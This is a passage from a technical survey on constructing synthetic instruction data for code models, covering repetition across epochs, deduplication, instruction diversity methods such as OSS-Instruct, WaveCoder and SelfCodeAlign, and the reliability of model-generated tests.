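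The training data were responses with long reasoning to mathematics, coding and general requests. The benchmarks were two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. With Olmo3-7B as the student, 16 epochs on 3,200 instances beat one epoch on 51,200, raising the score from 17.7% to 42.3% on AIME 2024, from 22.3% to 39.2% on AIME 2025, and from 11.5% to 34.0% on GPQA. Two Qwen3 base models showed the same pattern. The team had tuned each model's learning rate on the single-epoch run, which should have favored the larger dataset.

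The 11.5% on GPQA is a clue to what happened, because guessing among four options would give 25%. The students trained for one epoch often failed to finish. They continued reasoning until they reached the limit of 30,000 tokens and never gave an answer. A separate breakdown of GPQA results for Olmo3-7B shows this:

| Training | Answers finished | Correct, of those finished | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
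| 1 epoch on 51,200 instances | 30.8% | 43.0% | 13.3% |
| 4 epochs on 12,800 | 61.6% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| 16 epochs on 3,200 | 98.6% | 40.6% | 40.0% |

The overall scores here are higher than in the paper's main results for the same settings, but the pattern is the same. Overall accuracy is the share of answers the student finished multiplied by the share of those that were correct. If the single-epoch student had finished 98.6% of its answers and still got 43.0% of them right, it would have scored 42.4%, slightly more than the student trained for 16 epochs. On this calculation, repetition taught the student to finish its answers but did not improve its reasoning.

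That conclusion is a little too strong, because the two students finished different sets of questions. The single-epoch student may have finished mainly the easy ones. In that case, the 16-epoch student reached the same accuracy on a harder set, and its reasoning did improve. Comparing the students on the questions both finished would help settle this, as would cutting off the reasoning at a fixed length and requiring an answer.

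For code, the explanation matters more than the size of the gain. A builder whose training responses contain thousands of tokens of reasoning should measure how often the student finishes its answers, and try more epochs if it often doesn't. Students trained on short responses, such as those in Code Alpaca, have much less trouble stopping, so they will probably gain less from repetition. The experiment's training data included coding instances, but it used no coding benchmark, so the size of the effect on code is unknown.

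Repetition also stopped helping after enough epochs. Kopiczko and colleagues measured how often the student's most probable next token matched the training response. For Olmo3-7B, the match rate rose from 75.7% after one epoch to 98.0% after 16 and 100% after 32, and the benchmark scores levelled off at about the same point. Further repetition harmed the smaller Qwen3-4B, whose average score peaked at 29.1% with eight epochs on 6,400 instances and fell to 12.4% with 128 epochs on 400.

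More distinct instances still helped when the number of epochs stayed the same and the teacher was good. In an experiment on mathematics data from an 8-billion-parameter teacher, training for 16 epochs gave an average of 26.1% with 400 instances and 35.5% with 1,600. With a 0.6-billion-parameter teacher, the same increase made almost no difference (20.6% and 20.8%). The larger runs also had four times as many updates, so the 9.4-point gain with the 8-billion-parameter teacher can't be attributed to distinct instances alone.

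This experiment repeats every instance equally, so it supports training for several epochs but not leaving accidental duplicates in the data. Someone who wants each instance to occur 16 times can deduplicate first and train for 16 epochs.

Evidence from code pretraining is less favorable to repetition, but also less controlled. *CodeAlchemy* (Gupta, Prasad and Panda, 2026) continued the pretraining of a 3-billion-parameter model on up to 600 billion tokens of raw code, code that a language model had rewritten to a common standard, or a mixture of several kinds of synthetic data. The raw and rewritten datasets had only 120 and 112 billion tokens, so the longer runs passed over them five times. The mixture was large enough for a single pass.

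| Data | HumanEval, 100 billion tokens | HumanEval, 600 billion | MBPP, 100 billion | MBPP, 600 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code | 28.7 | 31.1 | 58.7 | 52.9 |
| Rewritten code | 40.9 | 35.4 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Synthetic mixture | 40.2 | 46.3 | 38.6 | 43.9 |

Gupta and colleagues suggest that repeating the rewritten code worsened the model's poor MBPP result. But the score was already 5.6% before the model had completed one pass through the data, and a separate run of 125 billion tokens gave 11.9%, so repetition can't be the main cause of the low score. The paper's simpler explanation is that some MBPP problems use unconventional function names such as `is_Power_Of_Two`, which the rewriting changes to the standard `is_power_of_two`. A model trained only on standardized code then writes the standard name and fails the test, which calls the original one.

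The fall on HumanEval from 40.9% to 35.4%, or nine problems, is better evidence against repetition, since this naming problem doesn't explain it. But the raw-code model gained four problems over the same period, so five passes didn't harm both models. Without a run on 600 billion tokens of fresh rewritten code, we can't tell whether repetition or longer training on one style caused the drop. We also can't tell what caused the mixture's advantage, because the mixture contains different kinds of data as well as more of it.

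Instruction tuning can repair some of these differences in form. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned two of the long-trained models on the same five million Python tasks. Before fine-tuning, the raw-code model was nine points ahead of the mixture model on MBPP. Afterwards, the mixture model scored 63.2% and the raw-code model 57.4%.

### When to deduplicate

None of these experiments varied the number of copies of a few coding tasks while keeping the number of training updates equal. Such an experiment would directly test the claim in *WaveCoder* and would take little compute. Until someone runs it, the case for deduplicating instruction data depends partly on arithmetic rather than experimental evidence.

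Suppose users need task $i$ with relative frequency $w_i$, and the builder can divide a fixed number of exposures among the tasks. With the same learning curve as before, the aim is to maximize

$$\sum_i w_i\left(1-e^{-n_i/\tau}\right), \qquad \sum_i n_i = M,$$

where $n_i$ is the number of exposures to task $i$, $M$ is the total, and $\tau$ is 4. At the best division, one more exposure is worth the same for every task that gets any. This gives

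$$n_i - n_j = \tau \ln\frac{w_i}{w_j}.$$

If all tasks are equally useful, each should get the same number of exposures. If users need one task ten times as often as another, it should get only about nine more exposures. In the uneven dataset, three epochs give each of the 200 common tasks 117 more exposures than each of the other tasks. Even a large difference in demand couldn't justify that. The tasks a teacher tends to repeat also may not be the ones users need most.

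The result depends on the student learning the most from its first exposures to an instance. With long reasoning, the student may improve little in the first few passes, before it learns to finish its answers. Training on fewer instances for more epochs could then work better. That still isn't a reason to keep accidental duplicates, because they repeat whatever the teacher happened to write most often.

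For a dataset written by a teacher, the following order makes sense:

1. Deduplicate before setting aside a development set. Otherwise copies on both sides of the split can inflate the score, as they did for Allamanis, and the builder may choose the wrong dataset or the wrong number of epochs.
2. Remove exact repeats of an instruction and response together. Extra epochs can replace the lost exposures, and nothing distinct disappears.
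3. Work through the largest groups of near-duplicates next. Reducing a group of 40 to one or two changes the weights far more than removing a copy from each of 20 pairs, and it takes fewer decisions about borderline cases.
4. Be cautious with small groups. A loose filter may delete tasks that differ in one important word, and the fuzzy filter in *Open Thoughts* gave no consistent benefit for code.
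5. If several responses per instruction are useful, choose the number deliberately and keep it roughly equal. Four did better than 16 on the code benchmarks in *Open Thoughts*.
6. Choose the number of epochs after deduplicating. Try two, four and eight, for instance, and record both the development score and the share of answers that the student finishes.

A test of whether deduplication helped should compare models trained for the same number of updates on the original data, the deduplicated data and a random subset of the original that is the same size as the deduplicated data. Two or three runs of each are worthwhile because the differences in published experiments are often no larger than a few problems. If the deduplicated data does only as well as the original, it is still the better choice because later checks have fewer instances to process.

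## Widening the range of instructions

Deduplication doesn't add missing kinds of task, so the builder has to get them from another source. There is good evidence that adding them helps with artificial tasks and with whole categories of programming work, but much less evidence that more variety among ordinary coding exercises helps.

### More rules or more examples of each

In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) trained small language models to rewrite strings. Each example contains a rule, such as `aa → bac`, and a string, such as `caaba`. The model must replace the leftmost `aa`, which gives `cbacba`. The rule serves as the instruction, so the team could change the number of instructions without changing anything else about the task.

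They trained six-layer GPT-2 models from scratch on one million examples and tested them on 100,000 examples with unseen rules. Because the number of training examples was fixed, more rules meant fewer examples of each.

| Distinct rules | Examples per rule | Performance on unseen rules |
|---|---|---|
| fewer than 300 | more than 3,300 | never generalizes |
| about 400 | about 2,500 | rises sharply |
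| 1,000 or more | 1,000 or fewer | always generalizes |

Zhang and colleagues don't explain the threshold. A plausible explanation is that a model can memorize what to do for each of 200 rules, but with 1,000 rules it is easier to learn the general operation. The threshold of 400 doesn't apply directly to code models, because the models in the study started with no knowledge. A code model has already seen millions of programs, so it needs far less help to work out what "sort this list" means.

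Training on a large number of rules wasn't enough for models to generalize when the rules all followed the same pattern. The team made three restricted sets of rules, using repeated letters (`aaabbbccc`), repeated blocks (`abcabc`) or mirrored blocks (`abccbaabc`). They trained models on rules with many repetitions and tested them on rules with few. Models trained on a single pattern got none of the test examples right, and combining repeated letters with repeated blocks didn't help. Models trained on all three patterns reached high accuracy with 5,000 rules, but 500 were too few. The nearest equivalent in code to rules that share one pattern is a dataset with thousands of different instructions that all ask for short functions on lists.

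Varied inputs helped too. In another test, the text to be replaced occurred between 1 and 20 times in each string. With 1,000 rules, accuracy was 41% when every training string contained one occurrence, and 94% when the number varied among 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20. With 500 rules, varying the number gave 62%, while using the same number in every string never gave more than 7%.

In the experiments, giving a few rules most of the examples made models trained on 1,000 rules do much worse but hardly affected models trained on 10,000 or more, because with that many rules, plenty still had enough examples to learn from. If code behaves the same way, a few heavily repeated tasks do less damage in a dataset that also has many other tasks. However, the string rules all exercise the same skill, so learning one helps with the rest much more than learning to sort a list helps with querying a database.

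The team tested a pretrained model by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on 40,000 sentences. The model had to replace a given word and encrypt the replacement by shifting its letters along the alphabet. In 40% of cases the word was absent, and the model had to leave the sentence unchanged. With few distinct instructions, the model learned only to leave sentences unchanged. With 9,000 instructions, discarding half the data hurt performance only when it was done unevenly.

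### Adding general instructions to coding data

Zhang, Wang and Charton moved on to real code models in *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024), which they extended later that year in *Only-IF*. An algebra experiment in the extended version suggests what to expect. They trained Mistral-7B to apply rules such as $a^2-b^2=(a+b)(a-b)$ to long expressions, splitting a fixed number of examples between the rules they would test and unrelated rules. Accuracy on more deeply nested expressions was highest when the mixture included some unrelated rules and fell again when it included too many.

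For code, they started with 20,000 instances of OSS-Instruct, whose tasks a teacher model wrote from snippets of open-source code. They replaced some of these with random instances from Stanford Alpaca's general dataset, which covers tasks such as writing letters and answering factual questions. The table gives the average score on HumanEval, HumanEval+, MBPP and MBPP+.

| General instances out of 20,000 | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | CodeQwen-7B |
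|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.2 | 65.4 |
| 1,000 | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| 2,000 | 67.1 | 68.1 |
| 3,000 | 66.2 | 67.9 |
| 5,000 | 64.5 | 66.9 |

The table omits the run with 4,000 general instances. For that run, the paper lists the same scores for both models on every benchmark, so at least one of the two rows must be a mistake.

Both students did best with 10% general data. Nearly all of DeepSeek-Coder's improvement came from HumanEval, where it solved ten more problems, while its MBPP score fell by 0.3 points. CodeQwen improved on both benchmarks. Each figure seems to come from one training run, but the evidence is stronger because both models peaked at the same percentage.

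Zhang and colleagues also stress that DeepSeek-Coder had a higher average score when trained on 20,000 mixed instances (67.1) than on 75,000 coding instances (66.4). The difference is three more HumanEval problems and about five more MBPP+ problems, with identical scores on the other two benchmarks. According to the earlier version of the paper, the training methods also differed, since the runs with 75,000 instances updated all the model's weights and the smaller ones used LoRA. The result is better described as a tie, which is still interesting because one dataset was almost four times as large. However, it may mean only that the extra 55,000 coding instances added little.

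General data gave smaller gains at the larger size. Replacing 1,000 of the 75,000 instances with general data raised the average to 68.1, and replacing 15,000 raised it to 67.2. When the team also added a dataset of step-by-step reasoning, the averages ranged from 65.9 to 68.4 with no clear pattern, which suggests that chance alone can move them by a point or so.

It is also unclear whether variety causes the improvement. General instructions may just make a base model better at following requests, as the *Only-IF* experiments on general-purpose models suggest. Mistral-7B fine-tuned on 20,000 problems in mathematics, code and logic averaged 39.1 over a broad set of benchmarks. Tripling the number of such problems raised the average only to 40.4, while replacing half of the original 20,000 with general instructions from the OpenOrca dataset raised it to 44.9. Most of that gain came from one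 benchmark that tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, where the score rose from 25.3 to 43.9. Without this benchmark, the average rose from 47.3 to 49.0.

Someone fine-tuning a base model can try replacing 5% to 10% of the data with general instructions, with almost no extra work or expense. If the student has already had general instruction tuning, there is less reason to expect a benefit.

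### Variety in instructions and in responses

In *From Macro to Micro*, Li and colleagues also tested chat datasets of 20,000 and 30,000 instances. Besides using topics and tokens, they measured variety by having a language model give each instruction about four tags for what it involves, then counting the distinct tags. The table gives the estimated change in the comparison score when variety increases from the lowest to the highest level their pool allowed.

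| What varied | 10,000 instances | 20,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of instructions | +2.4 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| Tags of instructions | +4.9 | +3.8 | +2.1 |
| Tokens in instructions | −5.5 | −2.8 | −1.8 |
| Tokens in responses | +5.4 | +6.7 | +10.1 |

Varying topics and tags helps less as the dataset grows, probably because a larger sample covers more of the pool even without selection for variety. At 30,000 instances, the dataset already used a quarter of the available instructions.

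Tags mattered more than topics. In code, two tasks could both belong to the topic "data processing", while one has the tags "CSV" and "missing values" and the other has "JSON" and "sorting". Counting tags is an easy way to find gaps in a dataset that counting topics would miss.

The effect of varied response tokens is harder to use. Response length was the best single predictor of the score, but it doesn't explain the effect, which was much the same when Li and colleagues restricted all responses to about 500 tokens. A richer vocabulary probably doesn't explain it either, because they found no clear relationship when they counted whole words instead of the model's own tokens.

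### Leaving out a kind of task

Yu and colleagues report the clearest result about variety in programming data. Their WaveCoder dataset has 19,915 instances covering four tasks: writing new code (11,370), summarizing existing code (3,165), repairing code (3,144) and translating code into another programming language (2,236). They removed one task at a time and fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on the remaining data.

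HumanEvalFix gives the model a faulty function to repair. In HumanEvalExplain, the model describes a function and then has to write it again from its own description. Both scores are averages over six programming languages.

| Training data | HumanEval | HumanEvalFix | HumanEvalExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 49.4 | 29.0 | 34.6 |
| All four kinds | 64.0 | 49.4 | 41.3 |
| Without repair | 60.9 | 15.7 | 41.2 |
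| Without new code | 53.6 | 47.4 | 40.5 |
| Without translation | 60.9 | 49.3 | 41.6 |
| Without summaries | 61.5 | 45.6 | 28.4 |

Without the repair tasks, the student repaired barely half as many functions as the base model had before any tuning. The same thing happened on a smaller scale with summaries. Tuning a student on some kinds of task can therefore make it worse at the kinds left out.

The student can't have lost its knowledge of Python and Java, since it still wrote new functions well. It may have treated repair requests as a task it knew, for example by describing the faulty code instead of correcting it. This fits other results in the paper, where the same base model scored 40.8% on HumanEvalFix after training on OSS-Instruct, which has no separate repair category, and 45.2% after training on Code Alpaca. Reading 50 of the failed answers would probably show whether this happened.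 If the problem is the form of the answer, a few hundred repair instances might fix it.

Yu and colleagues also conclude that the tasks help each other, because dropping any one of them lowered the HumanEval score. The evidence is weak, because dropping a task also shrank the training set. Removing just repair, translation or summaries meant the student solved four or five fewer HumanEval problems, but it also meant 11% to 16% fewer training instances and, if the number of epochs stayed the same, fewer updates. Replacing the removed instances with more of another kind would have been a fairer test.

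### Writing tasks from code snippets

A teacher that works from a short seed list has to supply most of the variety itself. Code Alpaca got about 950 tasks from each of its 21 seeds. Public code is a much larger source of starting points, and several teams have turned it into instructions. *Magicoder* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OSS-Instruct, which shows the teacher a few random lines of code. *WaveCoder* selected functions that were unlike each other. *SelfCodeAlign* (Wei, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) reduced each function to a list of concepts before writing a task.

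| | OSS-Instruct | WaveCoder | SelfCodeAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 80,000 snippets in nine languages | functions from GitHub, mostly Python, PHP, Go and Java | 250,000 Python functions |
| Teacher | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, with GPT-4 as checker | CodeQwen1.5-7B |
| Instances | 75,000 | 19,915 | 74,000 |
| Student | Code Llama Python 7B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | CodeQwen1.5-7B |
| HumanEval-type score | 34.1 to 55.5 (HumanEval+) | 49.4 to 64.0 (HumanEval) | 45.7 to 67.1 (HumanEval+) |
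| MBPP-type score | 45.4 to 52.6 (MBPP+) | 60.6 to 62.8 (MBPP) | 60.2 to 65.2 (MBPP+) |

The scores can't be used to rank the methods, because the students started at different levels. But every student improved far more on HumanEval than on MBPP, although both consist of short Python tasks. A student that had become better at programming in general should have improved on both, so part of the HumanEval gain probably comes from getting better at handling the form of its problems.

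OSS-Instruct is the simplest of the methods. A program picks a file from a filtered collection of open-source code and copies between 1 and 15 consecutive lines as a seed. It puts the seed into a prompt that tells the teacher to use it as inspiration, and the teacher writes a problem and its solution in one completion. The program then removes identical instances and those that share a seed.

The snippet doesn't have to make sense on its own. In one of the paper's examples, a single shell command that runs a script called `makeErrorFile` led to a task about writing error files from a dataset. Import lines for a motor simulator led to a task about training a controller for an electric motor, and the opening of a Java class with "bank" in its name led to a small banking system. Code Alpaca's seeds seem unlikely to have led to any of these tasks.

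Wei and colleagues also compared their OSS-Instruct data with HumanEval, using a similarity score that gives rare words more weight. On average, OSS-Instruct was less similar to HumanEval than either Code Alpaca or an evolved dataset. This makes it less likely that the student models improved because their training tasks resembled the test, though a low average doesn't rule out a few close copies.

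None of the *Magicoder* experiments isolates variety, but three of them narrow down what matters.

In one experiment, the team skipped the teacher and collected 75,000 functions with comments, largely from the same files, then trained the student to write each function from its comment. The student's HumanEval+ score didn't change, and its average in six other languages fell from 29.6% to 24.1%. Real code is varied, so variety alone isn't enough. The teacher writes a clear request and an answer that fits it, whereas comments in real projects are often unclear or don't match their functions.

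Another experiment split the data by programming language.

| Training data | HumanEval+ (Python) | Six other languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 | 29.6 |
| 43,000 Python instances | 47.6 | 32.7 |
| 32,000 instances in other languages | 44.5 | 38.3 |
| Both | 55.5 | 37.8 |

Training without any Python instances still raised the Python score by 10.4 points, or 17 problems. Some of this gain must come from learning to answer requests in general. When the other languages were added to the Python data, the student solved another 13 problems. This gain could come from variety or from extra training, since the combined dataset is 74% larger and the student trained on it for the same number of epochs, which gave it 74% more updates. A run with 75,000 Python instances would have separated the two effects.

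In the last experiment, a weaker open model, Mixtral-8x7B, wrote 20,000 instances. The student trained on them scored 55.5% on HumanEval+, the same as with 75,000 instances from GPT-3.5, and 2.2 points lower on MBPP+. The teacher scored 39.6% on HumanEval+, so a student can outscore its teacher on this benchmark. The team suggests this may be because the snippet helps the teacher write a sound solution. Another possible explanation is that tuning brings out abilities the student already had.

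Magicoder-S, the further-trained version of the model, reached 66.5% on HumanEval+. Its training also included an open evolved dataset of 110,000 instances that is known to contain HumanEval problems, so the 55.5% is the more reliable figure.

### WaveCoder's choice of code

WaveCoder begins with CodeSearchNet, a collection of two million functions and comments from GitHub. Yu and colleagues removed very long or very short functions and those containing words on Code Alpaca's blacklist. If this is the list inherited from Stanford Alpaca, it must have excluded a lot of everyday programming, such as reading files, before they selected functions for variety.

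They then embedded the remaining functions and chose among them with an algorithm called KCenterGreedy. It starts with one function and keeps adding whichever function is farthest from everything it has chosen so far. If $S$ is the current selection and $d$ the distance between two embeddings, the next choice is

$$x_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{x}\; \min_{s \in S} d(x,s).$$

If four functions sit at positions 0, 1, 2 and 10 on a line and the algorithm starts from 0, it picks 10, then 2, and leaves 1 until last because 1 is close to both 0 and 2. This works well for avoiding near-duplicate seeds. But the function at 10 might be far from the rest because it is machine-generated or broken, and the algorithm would still pick it early. The clustering method of Tsai and colleagues discards such outliers.

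The rest of the pipeline produces the instances:

1. GPT-4 writes a definition of each of the four kinds of task, and the developers add requirements by hand.
2. GPT-3.5 receives a definition, a piece of code and some examples, and writes an instruction with its solution.
3. GPT-4 checks the instance against a list of rules, one at a time, and labels it good or bad.
4. Both good and bad instances, with GPT-4's comments, go back into the pool of examples for later prompts.

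Self-Instruct shows the teacher only examples to imitate. Here the teacher also receives examples of what to avoid.

The task ablation above removes types of instance from the finished dataset, so it doesn't test how the code was chosen. Testing that would require replacing KCenterGreedy with a random selection of the same size and rerunning the rest of the pipeline.

WaveCoder scores 3.5 points higher than Code Alpaca on HumanEval, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the seeds, because the teacher, the checking of instances and the mixture of tasks also changed.

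Another result in the same paper shows the effect of changing only the teacher. Yu and colleagues kept the WaveCoder instructions and had GPT-4 write new responses. The DeepSeek-Coder student's HumanEval score rose from 64.0% to 72.0%, or 13 more problems, which is over twice the gap between WaveCoder and Code Alpaca. The better responses made hardly any difference on MBPP (62.8% and 63.6%) and none on repair or explanation.

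The task mixture probably accounts for some of WaveCoder's advantage on other benchmarks. A 13-billion-parameter Code Llama scored 4.2 points higher on HumanEvalFix and 10.6 points higher on HumanEvalExplain when trained on WaveCoder's data than when trained on Code Alpaca. WaveCoder's data includes over 3,000 summary tasks, which are close to what HumanEvalExplain tests. These results support adding missing kinds of task, but they provide little evidence on whether the seeds for each kind need to be varied.

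### From code to concepts

A teacher that is given a code snippet may write tasks that are too similar to it. SelfCodeAlign instead turns the snippet into a list of concepts, then generates the task from that list. It also uses no separate teacher, because the base model writes all the data it is later trained on.

Wei, Cassano and colleagues began with five million documented Python functions. They removed those that failed a type checker, had poor documentation, matched a benchmark or nearly duplicated another function, which left 250,000. For each one, the model lists the programming concepts it contains. The model then writes a task from a second prompt, which contains these concepts, a random difficulty (easy, medium or hard) and a random form (function, class or program). Since a base model needs examples to follow, the prompts draw on 21 worked examples the team prepared by hand.

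Suppose the seed function reads a server log and counts the errors per day. The concepts might be regular expressions, dates and counting with a dictionary. With the settings "medium" and "class", the model could write: "Create a class that reads lines of text from a weather station and returns the number of storms in each month." The new task requires the same skills, but a reader couldn't identify the original function from it.

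The model then writes several responses with tests and keeps one that passes, a step that belongs to quality checking rather than variety.

To compare different versions of the method, the team used a random 37,000 of the seeds.

| Seeds | Route to the instruction | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered functions | directly from the code | 59.8 |
| Random snippets | through concepts | 64.0 |
| Filtered functions | through concepts | 65.2 |

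This comparison is the closest any of these papers comes to testing the variety of seeds by itself. Wei and colleagues describe the concepts from random snippets as more diverse but less coherent. The student trained on them solved two fewer problems, a negligible difference. So extra variety at this stage brought no visible benefit on HumanEval+, the only benchmark used for this comparison. It might have helped on a benchmark with a wider range of tasks than short Python functions.

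The concept step made a larger difference of about nine problems. The team attributes this to raw code in the prompt, which makes the prompt unlike anything the base model saw in training and distracts the model. If that is right, an instruction-tuned teacher in 2026 would gain less from the step. The step can still be worthwhile because it makes the teacher less likely to copy from the seed.

With all its seeds, SelfCodeAlign also beat two older datasets cut to the same 74,000 instances. CodeQwen1.5-7B scored 67.1% on HumanEval+ after training on the data it had generated itself, 61.6% with OSS-Instruct and 59.1% with an open version of Evol-Instruct. Here too, the datasets differed in the source of their responses as well as in their instructions. When GPT-4o answered SelfCodeAlign's instructions, the model scored 65.9%, solving two fewer problems than with its own tested answers.

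The last two datasets came from the same teacher, GPT-3.5, so they offer a rough comparison of code snippets with evolved exercises. The model trained on snippet-based tasks solved four more problems. In the Tree-of-Evolution experiments, the model trained on evolved tasks solved nine more. These results don't contradict each other, because Tree-of-Evolution evolved tasks that came from code snippets, while the usual open versions of Evol-Instruct evolve Code Alpaca's tasks. Since snippets supply topics and evolution makes the tasks harder, it is sensible to generate tasks from code and then evolve them once.

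Data from a slightly stronger teacher isn't always better than data the student generates itself. StarCoder2-3B scored 35.4% on HumanEval+ when trained on its own data and 34.1% when trained on data from Llama-3-8B, but 42.1% with data from the much larger DeepSeek-Coder-33B.

### New instructions for existing code

*InverseCoder* reverses the usual process by generating instructions from code. It starts with a dataset of instructions and responses, and a code model trained on it. For each response, the model writes new instructions that the code would satisfy, then judges whether each instruction matches the code. The developers then train the base model again on the old and new instances together.

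The idea is that a model can describe code more easily than it can write it. A function that returns the two highest distinct prices in a list could answer a request about prices, exam scores or race times, but the original dataset contains only one of these requests. Adding the others helps the student learn that different requests can lead to the same program.

The method widens the range of instructions but not of programs. If the dataset has no code that queries a database, new instructions written for its existing code won't cover database queries. It also adds repeated responses by design. The method may be useful to a builder whose users phrase their requests in many different ways, but it won't help if the student models fail because their training data lacks the relevant library.

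At the other extreme, a builder can collect far more seeds. OpenCodeInstruct (2025) has 1.43 million seed instructions and 5 million instances, or about 3.5 instances per seed, compared with 950 for Code Alpaca, so the teacher has much less to invent. More seeds don't guarantee variety, because a million seeds can still include thousands of versions of the same exercise. The number of clusters they cover is a better measure of variety than the number of seeds. For a builder who needs only 50,000 instances, choosing them evenly from the clusters of a large existing dataset may be cheaper than generating new ones.

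### Recombining concepts

SelfCodeAlign takes the concepts for each task from a single function, so it mostly produces combinations that programmers have already used. Newer methods collect concepts from many sources and mix them. A list of 1,000 concepts gives about 166 million possible sets of three.

Most of those sets would make poor tasks. For example, the teacher could combine binary search, sending email and matrix inversion into one instruction only by inventing an awkward story to connect them, as happened when evolution combined lowercase letters with emoji. Recombination also can't supply a concept that is missing from all the seeds. It needs a broad starting collection and a way to reject combinations that don't fit together.

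The strongest evidence for recombination comes from Combinatorial Synthesis. Training on its problems led to a LiveCodeBench score 2.6 points higher than training on an equal number from KodCode. However, the two sets came with different tests, and in reinforcement learning better tests can help as much as better problems.

*EpiCoder* (2025) arranges the concepts in a tree. Its model is a program's syntax tree, in which a loop contains statements and each statement contains expressions. A feature tree does the same for what programs do. An invented fragment might look like this:

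```text
data processing
    reading files
        CSV
        JSON
    cleaning
        missing values
        duplicate rows
concurrency
    threads
    locks
```

An easy task could use only the feature "CSV", while a harder one could ask for a program that reads a CSV file, fills in missing values and lets several threads update the result safely. Taking more features from the tree makes the task more complex, so the builder can control difficulty without having the teacher add arbitrary rules. *EpiCoder* applies this approach to tasks ranging from single functions to whole files and reports strong results at both levels.

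Neighbouring features in a tree are more likely to make sense together than features drawn from a flat list, so fewer combinations fail. The tree also makes gaps easy to find. If "data processing" has 8,000 instances and "concurrency" has 30, the builder can sample the smaller branch more often, which is impossible when a teacher chooses the topics. One could measure the tree's contribution by giving the same teacher the same features as a flat list and comparing students trained on equal numbers of instances.

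### Choosing the sources

The right source depends on what the dataset lacks, so it makes sense to start by listing the tasks the student will have to do. Someone building an assistant for a company's data team might list writing SQL queries, fixing existing scripts, explaining old code and writing tests. With a language model as the labeler, counting the dataset's instances of each task takes an afternoon.

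| What is missing | Where to get it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A whole kind of task, such as repair | a separate prompt for that kind, with real code as the seed | the teacher invents faults that programmers don't make |
| Topics and libraries | snippets from projects like those of the intended users | popular topics crowd out the rest |
| Combinations of skills | recombined concepts or features | tasks that don't make sense |
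| Different ways of asking | new instructions for existing code | many copies of the same program |
| Obeying plain instructions | 5% to 10% general data | fewer coding tasks |

Adding missing kinds of task should come first, because this had by far the largest effect in WaveCoder's ablation. Even a kind of task that will be rare in use needs some examples, because without them the student may do worse at it than the base model did.

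For topics, random snippets are a good default. Nobody has yet shown that selecting them more cleverly works better, and SelfCodeAlign's filtered functions were only two problems ahead. Removing near-duplicate seeds is still worthwhile because it takes little effort, and limiting how many snippets come from one project is worthwhile too. However, random sampling reproduces the mix of topics in public code, which has a lot of web development and little industrial control software. *Magicoder* set quotas for programming languages, with 40,000 snippets of Python and 5,000 of each of the other eight. A builder can do the same for libraries or application areas.

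Licences and terms of service can also determine which code and teacher model are used. *Magicoder* and *SelfCodeAlign* used permissively licensed code. Some companies' terms of service forbid using a model's output to train competing models, which was one reason for training CodeQwen on its own output.

A small trial that changes only the seeds is worth running before paying for a full dataset. The trial compares 10,000 instances generated from the old seeds with 10,000 from the new ones, using the same prompt, the same teacher for the responses and the same number of training updates. The test set should include every kind of task on the list, because HumanEval doesn't test SQL or explaining old code. If the only gain from the new seeds is three or four more HumanEval problems solved, the trial hasn't shown a difference between the two sets of seeds.

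## Checking quality and selecting instances

More varied instructions help only if enough of the instances are sound. In the 2022 Self-Instruct audit, 46% of instances had at least one fault. Current teachers do far better, but a dataset builder must still decide what to check and how much to discard.

### What can be wrong with an instance

Take an invented example:

> Write a Python function `longest_streak(days)` that returns the length of the longest run of consecutive days on which a user logged in. `days` is a list of day numbers.

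The teacher answers:

```python
def longest_streak(days):
    best = run = 1
    for a, b in zip(days, days[1:]):
        run = run + 1 if b == a + 1 else 1
        best = max(best, run)
    return best
```

This code wrongly returns 1 for an empty list, since a user who never logged in has no streak. It also returns 2 instead of 3 for the list 3, 1, 2, but that is partly due to the instruction, which doesn't specify whether the days are in order. When an instruction is vague, whether a response is correct can depend on how the instruction is interpreted.

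Sometimes the code works but doesn't fit the instruction. If the function returned the first day of the streak instead of its length, it would correctly solve a different task. An instruction can also be unsolvable. For example, an evolution round might add "The list may be unsorted. Don't read every element." No program can satisfy that, but the teacher will probably still respond with code.

### Running the code and testing it

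Running a response is the easiest check. It finds syntax errors, missing imports and endless loops, but it misses the fault in `longest_streak`, which runs without error. To detect that fault, the builder needs tests with the correct expected outputs, and usually a model writes those too. The table shows four tests it might write.

| Test | Result | What it tells the builder |
|---|---|---|
| `longest_streak([4, 5, 6, 9]) == 3` | passes | little, since it misses the fault |
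| `longest_streak([]) == 0` | fails | the code is wrong |
| `longest_streak([]) == 1` | passes | nothing, since the test has the same error |
| `longest_streak([3, 1, 2]) == 3` | fails | the code is wrong if the list can be unsorted |

A model is more likely to write the third test if the faulty code is in its context. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs from five models and had the models write tests for them. The tests exposed 14% of the faults when the models wrote them after the code, compared with 25% when they wrote them from the task description alone. Both rates are low partly because the team left out programs that crashed or failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests. Step-by-step reasoning didn't remove the effect.

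Tests that miss errors are probably a bigger problem than tests that copy them. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that most generated tests that pass on a faulty program also pass on the corrected version. Like the first test in the table, these tests never reach the error. Writing the tests before the code helps with copied errors, but catching missed ones takes more demanding inputs.

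In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues, 2025), expert programmers found the same weakness when they reviewed the generated tests for 300 Python instances. They rated 21% of the test sets as correct and complete, and another 54% as correct but incomplete. The generated tests also rejected good code. Of the responses that failed them, 49% passed tests that junior programmers had written, although the junior programmers' tests may have missed faults in some of those responses.

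Requiring a response to pass every test can make wrong tests reject even more correct programs. The best test-writing model that Wang and colleagues built for XCoder wrote tests that agreed with HumanEval's reference solutions 78.7% of the time. If errors occur independently, a correct program has a $0.787^{12}$, or about 6%, chance of passing all 12 generated tests and a 91% chance of passing at least eight. Wrong tests probably cluster on certain tasks, so the true chance of passing all 12 would be higher.

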